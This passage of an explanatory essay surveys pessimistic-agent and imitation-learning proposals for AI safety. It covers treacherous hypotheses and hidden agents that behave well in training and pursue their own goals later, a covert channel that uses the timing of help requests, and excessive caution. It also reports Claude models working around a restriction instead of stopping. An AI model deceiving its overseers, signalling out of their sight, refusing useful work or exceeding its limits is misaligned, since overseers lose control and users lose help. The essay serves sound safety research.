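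Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit how often the imitator asks. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\;\le\;|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking tends to zero, as it does for the pessimistic agent. But an imitator that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy a bound of this kind and still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

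With three actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the right-hand side is about $7\times10^{15}$. A related theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause an event that the demonstrator would almost never cause. Over 1,000 steps with the same values, that limit is below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about $e^{-19{,}000{,}000}$, so in practice the theorem protects only against things the demonstrator would essentially never do.

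A small simulation went much better than these bounds suggest. The imitator learned to choose restaurants for a travel agent's three fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of the agent. In 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The bound for this case, assuming the models start with equal probabilities, is about $2\times10^{50}$.

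Nobody has built such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how to approximate one tractably, so they couldn't test whether it would have kept the teacher talking. They also accept that a person would have to stay available to answer, and that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

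### What engineers do about the same failure

Engineers can also be pessimistic about the reward by training several reward models and scoring each reply by its lowest rating, or by its average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models rate one reply 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and another 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. The second reply has the higher average, but the first wins on lowest rating, 0.6 to 0.2. This method applies the uncertainty penalty from offline reinforcement learning to the reward models instead of to the action.

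Taking the lowest rating from several reward models works only if the models make different mistakes, and it probably wouldn't have helped with the silent teacher. Any sensible sentiment classifier would rate an empty reply as neutral, so every model in the ensemble would give it 0.5. Using the lowest rating might even favour silence, because the models' ratings of real replies would vary more. The fault was in adding up sentiment scores. A pessimistic imitator would instead address this case by assigning a low probability to a teacher staying silent.

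Ensembles could also approximate the pessimistic imitator's set of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

Another option is a stronger penalty. In the teacher experiment, lowering the limit from 20 to 10 nats gave better transcripts, but GPT-3.5-turbo still preferred the base model to the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that raising the penalty coefficient lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on mathematics problems. In a separate test that used training data from slightly outdated copies of the model, training was stable with two versions of the penalty and unstable without any.

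*APO* (2025), which studies models that reason about images, reports that a model trained without the penalty learned faster and was ahead at most steps, but then declined while the penalised model kept improving. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard algorithm without a penalty got worse during training when rewards were rare and came only at the end. However, the penalty in that paper held the model near its own recent version, and the experiment didn't involve human imitation.

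These experiments measured task performance and stability. They support engineering conservatism, because some penalty often improves the score. They also explain why engineers remove the penalty when it doesn't help. They don't test whether a capable model would stay close to human behaviour in a new situation.

Engineers had already measured over-optimisation in 2023. The safety analysis added an explanation of it and a prediction that better imitation would hardly help. Testing this prediction would require improving the base model while keeping the divergence limit fixed, but the teacher experiment used only one base model.

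Its advice to track total divergence is relevant to a weakness in some current practice. *CatalyticMLLM* averages its penalty over the length of the output, so a 10-nat departure in a 1,000-token answer counts as only 0.01 nats per token. The analysis matters less directly for models trained with no penalty, because their developers have already given up the protection it criticises.

### Whether imitation is already safe enough

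Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter (2025), have since made an argument that narrows the case for pessimism. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate people very badly, which training discourages.

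Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. David Krueger made one of them in 2019: "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human behaviour than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version. Cohen and Hutter reply that people's behaviour is easy to tell apart from optimal behaviour that includes taking over the world, and that a model in which people act normally in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

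The 2024 theorem relies on models much like these, which behave like people until $E$ and then optimise. The two papers are compatible because the theorem holds even if such models have only a tiny weight. If such a model needs 100 extra bits, an imitator that acted on its own predictions would follow that model with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Reinforcement learning can raise that probability to nearly 1 within a limit of 69 nats, so the danger in the theorem comes from optimising against the imitation.

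Another of the six arguments is that a network might contain a hidden agent that imitates people during training and pursues its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that the only useful thing such an agent could do during training is approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

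Their main argument also has a gap. Nobody has data on how a person would use power that no person has ever held, so an imitator that somehow gained such power would have to extrapolate.

If the argument is right, pessimism is mainly useful for letting an agent surpass its demonstrator safely. Cohen and Hutter made a similar point in 2020. They acknowledged that an imitation learner could be expected to match its mentor while asking for help less and less, so their case for the pessimistic agent depended on informal arguments that it would outperform some mentors. On this view, safety-motivated pessimism is partly about performance, because developers content with human-level behaviour could use imitation alone.

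Developers already use reinforcement learning to go beyond imitation, so the 2025 argument doesn't cover the resulting models. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, and want regulators to restrict the spread of those agents.

Avoiding extinction is also a weak requirement. An ordinary imitator that switched off the monitor at one unfamiliar alarm in 200 would meet it but could still kill a patient. The pessimistic imitator in the example would never itself switch off the monitor.

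## Assumptions that frontier systems do not meet, and what approximations achieve

The pessimistic imitator is guaranteed to leave the patient's monitor on only if its hypotheses include a correct model of the nurse. The other strong safety theorems have similar conditions. A frontier system, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, is usually a single large neural network that nobody designed to meet these conditions.

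| Assumption | Results that need it | How a frontier system compares |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is among the hypotheses | The safety and performance theorems of Cohen and Hutter, the pessimistic imitator's guarantee, Kosoy's bound on lost reward | It has no explicit list of hypotheses, and no list short enough to use would contain an exact model of the world |
| The agent can compute a posterior | The same results | Training produces one set of weights, with only rough signs of how uncertain the network is |
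| A trusted mentor is available | Every guarantee that relies on deferral, including those of Plaut and colleagues | People can supervise some agents some of the time, and may answer late or overlook a danger |
| Rewards stay above zero | Only Cohen and Hutter's performance results | Developers can arrange this in training, but a language model in use usually gets no reward |
| The agent can measure novelty | The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues and of Liaw and Plaut | Standard detectors have failed even in a simple video game |

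The condition on rewards is the easiest to meet. If a training rule gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, developers can rescale these to 1 and 0.1 without changing which policy is best, as long as every run has the same length. The lack of rewards after training is a bigger obstacle, because a pessimistic agent needs them to learn that an unfamiliar action was harmless. If the porter steered the robot through the passage and no reward followed, the robot couldn't rule out the world-model in which entering the passage ends all reward.

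### Whether the truth is ever on the list

Cohen presented the pessimistic imitator in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the risk that training selects a model that has its own goals and behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Cohen's solution assumes that the true model of the demonstrator starts with a probability above zero. He finds this assumption more plausible for an imitator than for an agent that has to model the whole world, including its own computer, because an imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates.

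Paul Christiano replied that the correct hypothesis's starting probability might be far too small to be useful. He imagined N hypotheses about a person and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct one predicts something else. On each of the other decisions, the only hypothesis that disagrees with the rest is a wrong one. The imitator can't tell which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask every time. If the correct hypothesis starts at one in a million, the imitator has to ask about a million times. Christiano thought the starting probability for a correct model of a real person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

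Cohen accepted the arithmetic but thought the example was far from real life. He argued that the first observations would eliminate most wrong hypotheses. The number of requests would then depend on how probable the treacherous hypotheses, which predict perfectly until a well-chosen moment, are compared with the correct one. Christiano answered that if models are a trillion bits long, a treacherous one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the correct one, and $2^{100}$ requests would be unworkable. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model would be longer, because it has to compute both the correct predictions and when to depart from them.

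Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule under which the imitator asks less often. It acts only when the hypotheses supporting one action outweigh those supporting the other by more than $\epsilon$, the total starting probability of all the dangerous hypotheses. If the correct hypothesis has starting probability $\delta$, the number of requests is roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)+\epsilon/\delta$. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 0.1%, that is about 17 requests, ignoring constants. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for Bayesian predictors when the person's behaviour isn't random, but he thought there was a significant chance that $\epsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more.

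Evan Hubinger objected that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away" by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating in Cohen's setup represents the training process, which could still select a model with dangerous goals. Hubinger withdrew the objection but still thought most of the danger lay in how gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, differs from Bayesian updating.

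Abram Demski made a more basic criticism in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), arguing that the world is so complex that "no realistic hypothesis has all the answers". In his example, an imitator is learning to behave like a woman, Sally. A harmless hypothesis happens to be right about her opinions on flowers, and a dangerous one about her opinions on butter, which then unexpectedly becomes a big part of her life.

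Suppose the two hypotheses start equally probable, and the dangerous one assigns 90% probability to each of Sally's butter choices while the harmless one assigns 50%. After 16 such choices, the harmless hypothesis has less than 0.01% of their combined probability, so an imitator with $\alpha=0.0001$ drops it. If all the remaining hypotheses are dangerous, they can all predict the same harmful action, and the imitator will carry it out without asking.

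When the true hypothesis is on the list, the gambler's argument makes such a losing streak very unlikely. Neither hypothesis about Sally is true, so the argument doesn't protect the harmless one. Demski added that without a true hypothesis, rankings can oscillate forever, and a good hypothesis may fall without limit.

Cohen gave three answers. First, in a finite lifetime, some hypothesis will be best at the end, and its probability can never have been vanishingly small, because it would have been hard for it to recover from that. Second, an intelligent system would also invent new hypotheses, such as one that is right about both butter and flowers. Third, for every dangerous hypothesis that is right about butter, there should be a harmless one that is equally right about it, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of the two kinds.

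The first answer is weak as a safety argument, because designers have to choose $\alpha$ before they know how far the eventual winner will fall, and the winner might be dangerous. The third is stronger, but it requires a search that finds the harmless versions, and Cohen said he had no method that reliably does this. Demski said the third answer was new to him and he wasn't sure what he thought of it. The exchange didn't settle the matter, and neither of them showed that the lifetime guarantee holds when the truth is missing.

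### Getting several hypotheses out of one network

A perfect list of hypotheses would still be useless without a way to compare them. Deep learning represents one hypothesis at a time and improves it step by step, which Demski called the most important corner that deep learning cuts. Training and running 100 separate networks to compare them would take about 100 times as much computing as using one. Using earlier versions of the same network would take less computing, but they would be worse and too similar to each other. Demski also suspected that repeated training runs would tend to produce the same dangerous model, so even 100 might be far too few.

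Cohen replied that most of the work in any learning method goes into finding a good hypothesis, and that his imitator only has to keep the next-best ones too. He described his result as reducing inner alignment to "diverse-model-extraction from a neural network", and hoped that people who know more about neural networks would continue the work. He said that ten hours of failed attempts wouldn't show that this was impossible. Demski answered that people he knew had spent much longer on the idea and had concluded that it was fruitless.

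The commenter SoerenMind suggested sampling perhaps 100 hypotheses from an approximate posterior in a single training run, and asking the person about inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. It would be enough for at least one of the 100 to be safe in each situation that arises, and it could be a different one each time. This is a much weaker condition than having the truth among the 100, but nobody in the thread had a way to check it.

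Language models do contain some information about their own uncertainty. Plaut describes a study of the probabilities that 15 models gave to their chosen answers on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models tuned for chat, these probabilities poorly matched how often the model was right, and more capable models were no better calibrated. However, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct, and this link was stronger in more capable models.

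For example, a model that always gave 90% when right and 80% when wrong would be badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 85% would separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. This is enough for a method like KnowNo, which sets its cut-off from labelled examples. The pessimistic agent needs the probability of whole worlds that fit the evidence equally well, which a model's confidence in its answer to a question about the nitrogen cycle doesn't provide.

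### Relying on a mentor

A mentor also has to be ready to take over. Demski worried that a self-driving car might call for help during an emergency, while the person was sipping a drink. Cohen proposed warning the person a few steps before they might be needed. Until then, they could sit in a driving simulator, and a small team could cover many cars. He thought that a driver with five seconds to look at the road would crash hardly more often than an ordinary driver.

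Demski was more concerned that a dangerous hypothesis could choose when to trigger a request and use the timing to send a message to the outside world. Cohen agreed that this is a channel but considered it very narrow, because a hypothesis that triggers a request by predicting wrongly loses its place in the set and so can do this only once. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any channel, while Cohen doubted that 20 bits could cause a catastrophe.

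Plaut argues that nobody should deploy more agents in high-stakes work than people can at least partly supervise. If companies exceed that limit, the theorems that rely on a mentor no longer apply.

### An adversary that looks for the worst plausible world

In 2020, Cohen suggested a way to approximate the pessimistic agent without listing every world-model, and he develops it in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. The method uses a second learner, the adversary, to search for a single bad world that still fits the evidence.

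1. The agent acts in the real world and records what it observes and what reward it gets.
2. The adversary trains a world-model on these records. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it fits, must be close to that of the best model available. It can include a penalty for complexity.
3. Within that limit, the adversary makes the rewards in its model as low as possible.
4. The agent practises in the adversary's world and learns the policy that does best there.

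If $\ell(\nu)$ is the loss of world-model $\nu$ and $\Delta$ is the leeway the designers allow, the agent is looking for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu:\;\ell(\nu)\,\le\,\ell_{\min}+\Delta}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

A larger $\Delta$ makes the agent more pessimistic. When the loss measures improbability in bits, a leeway of $\Delta$ bits admits every model that is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as probable as the most probable one. In the earlier example with three world-models, the clear passage had a probability of 90% and the cable 2%, a difference of about 5.5 bits. The robot therefore takes the passage at a leeway of 5 bits, because the adversary can't use the cable model, but stays in the corridor at 6 bits, because the adversary can.

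In Cohen's example, the designers supply training data in which lies always get the lowest possible reward. The data fit a world in which every lie is punished, although the simplest explanation may be that only lies people can recognise are punished. The adversary can therefore choose the world in which every lie is punished, and by acting in it the agent learns that even a subtle new lie gets punished. For Cohen, the method's main advantage is that the agent can try new actions in the adversary's world, so they are no longer unfamiliar when it has to judge them in the real one.

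The post applies the same idea to a puzzle that Christiano and two co-authors posed in 2021. People label videos by whether a diamond is still in a room, and a network learns from these labels to report on the diamond. It might learn to report the information an AI system has about the diamond, or what a person watching the video would believe. Both kinds of report fit the labels, and they differ only when a thief fools the camera.

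Cohen suggests training several reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing. Alternatively, a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is there would push a single network towards "missing" wherever the labels don't determine the answer. This avoids having to get many hypotheses out of one network.

The argument about lying shows that a suitably harsh world fits the data, but not that the adversary will find it. If the adversary is itself a neural network, it might learn to punish only lies like those in the data, and the agent would then practise in a world where better lies are still rewarded. The choice of leeway also brings back a problem from the original theorem. If an event takes 20 extra bits to describe, the adversary needs about 20 bits of leeway to include a world in which that event ends all reward. With that much leeway, it can attach the same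 punishment to any harmless event that is equally simple to describe.

### An agent too cautious to act

Cohen and Shah both doubted that the 2020 agent would be useful at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Shah worried that it might always defer to its mentor. He still thought the work was valuable, and that people underrated the point that avoiding drastic actions in new situations is, in some sense, all that AI systems have to do to avoid an existential catastrophe.

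*Safety cases for Pessimism* responds to Shah's concern without mentioning him. Cohen first suggests adding training data, such as demonstrations by a mentor. Once the data show that a course of action turned out fine, the adversary can't claim otherwise. This works, but somebody has to provide the demonstrations, and each one removes a protection, as when the porter switched off the camera for cleaning.

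Cohen's second suggestion is to be pessimistic only about selected questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use ordinary averages for far-fetched questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. It would then spend no effort on the countless strange worlds that nobody can rule out. But the designers have to choose the questions. If a hospital made its robot pessimistic only about hitting patients, that pessimism would not protect against a hazard nobody had thought of, such as a cable. Selective pessimism gives up much of the original theorem's coverage in exchange for usefulness.

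He also suggests finding ways to make the bad world-models more complex, so that a smaller leeway is enough. If none of this works, he would rather have an agent that does too little than one that causes a catastrophe.

That preference is reasonable when doing nothing is safe, but Christiano asked in the 2021 thread whether many cautious systems might all stop at the same time. A hundred hospital robots with the same training would probably all classify the same night-time power failure as unfamiliar, and all call for a porter when every porter was busy. Patients could then go without urgent medicine, whereas a single idle robot would only delay a few deliveries.

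### Tests in small worlds

In 2021, a team advised by Cohen built a simpler variant of the pessimistic agent at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers collaborate on research for a few months. This variant keeps a range of estimates for the value of each action and scores the action by a low quantile of that range, instead of reasoning about whole world-models.

Suppose 90% of the hospital robot's estimates for the passage are 0.8 and 10% are 0. The average is 0.72, which is higher than the corridor's 0.6. The 5% quantile is 0, so a robot that uses it avoids the passage. The 20% quantile is 0.8, so a robot that uses that instead takes the passage.

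The test took place on a grid surrounded by cliffs, with random rewards and movements. Falling off a cliff meant a reward of 0 forever. The agent had a mentor who moved at random but never fell. The agent eventually stopped asking for help, earned more than the mentor, and never fell.

The result shows that this kind of agent can learn without a fatal mistake, at least in a tiny world. But a mentor who moves at random is easy to outdo, and the agent could keep revisiting the same squares, so it soon had plenty of data about each. The test also involved only one obvious danger. The score is much like an engineer's uncertainty penalty, so the experiment gives little evidence about events that depend on a long and complicated history.

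CoinRun gives a better test of whether an agent can recognise a change. In this video game, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. It had learned to go right, which during training was the same as going for the coin.

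*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent ask for its next move from an expert agent trained with the coin in random places. The paper tests five rules for when to ask, based on the agent's confidence in its actions, over 1,000 levels. All five beat playing without help. However, the agent mostly asked when it had reached the wall, after it had already missed the coin. A standard novelty detector did better, but asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector.

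To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the changed levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The first received the game's images, and asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The second received only the agent's internal representation of the game. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without, usually near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representation probably left out the coin, because going right had always been enough.

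Any method that relies on a network's own uncertainty has a serious problem with things the network doesn't represent. If a robot's network has never needed to represent cables, for example, a cable on the floor won't make it less confident. The pessimistic agent avoids this problem in theory by considering every world that a short enough program can describe.

Plaut summarises a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold, and under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including one that uses an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. The ensemble's failure is a bad sign for Cohen's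 hope of extracting diverse models, although ensembles built for that purpose might do better.

The fixed-chance rule is the same kind of random asking that did well in 2024. It works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin, and a long level gives it more chances to ask. As Plaut points out, the rule's success depends on the wrong goal being harmless in CoinRun. If touching the right-hand wall were fatal, an agent that asked only after failing for a while would often ask too late. The experiments can't show how the rules would perform when the first mistake does serious harm.

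### Telling a language model to quit

Developers can ask a language model to be cautious. Plaut describes a test of 12 models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses software tools over several steps. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The researchers ran every task with the standard instructions, with a sentence telling the model that it could quit, and with a detailed instruction about when it had to quit.

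| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The model may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The model must quit in specified situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The detailed instruction told the model to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, which is in effect worst-case reasoning in plain English. Safety rose by an average of 0.64 for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, more than for the open models, although their helpfulness sometimes fell further too. Helpfulness fell only slightly overall, which suggests that the models didn't apply the instruction literally, since an agent can almost never rule out every negative consequence.

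The test didn't include an instruction that told models to be careful without mentioning quitting, so it can't show whether the option to quit made the difference. It also used only one benchmark, and the average scores don't show whether the instruction prevented the worst failures. Even a perfect record would be limited evidence, because a model that caused harm on 2% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 144 without harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction, such as a fee for data, instead of stopping.

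### What carries over to frontier systems

KnowNo's guarantee carries over most easily. It needs no posterior and can apply to a frontier system as long as new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. But it comes from engineering conservatism and limits only how often the system fails.

Part of the pessimistic imitator's guarantee also survives, because it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose five networks predict what a nurse would do, and an agent gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If four networks give switching off the monitor a probability of 5% and the fifth gives it one in a million, the agent gives it one in a million. This works without computing a posterior, and no network has to be right about everything, as long as at least one is right about the monitor. The CoinRun results suggest that networks with the same training may all overlook the same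 thing.

Other ideas carry over as advice for designers. Training an agent against a plausible but hostile world-model and telling a language model when to quit are both worth trying. An agent that asks for help should do so before it acts, and its designers should check that its network represents the things that might be dangerous. Experiments so far modestly support some of this advice, but they don't show how much risk remains.

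Cohen and Hutter's bound on unprecedented events doesn't apply to frontier systems. It depends on the starting probabilities of the true world and of an altered copy of it, and a neural network assigns no such probabilities, so nobody can calculate how high $\beta$ would have to be for a frontier system, or how much leeway an adversary would need to provide the same protection. An approximation might still prevent many disasters, but its designers couldn't claim that the lifetime risk was below 1%.

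Losing a proven guarantee is a bigger problem for safety researchers than for engineers. The offline penalties also lose their guarantees when neural networks replace the linear models, but an engineer can measure the average delivery time over a thousand trips and see whether the penalty helped. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes a disaster on fewer than one trip in a million, the hospital would need about three million trips without a disaster. Those trips would also have to include the hazard, which is hard to arrange if nobody has thought of it.
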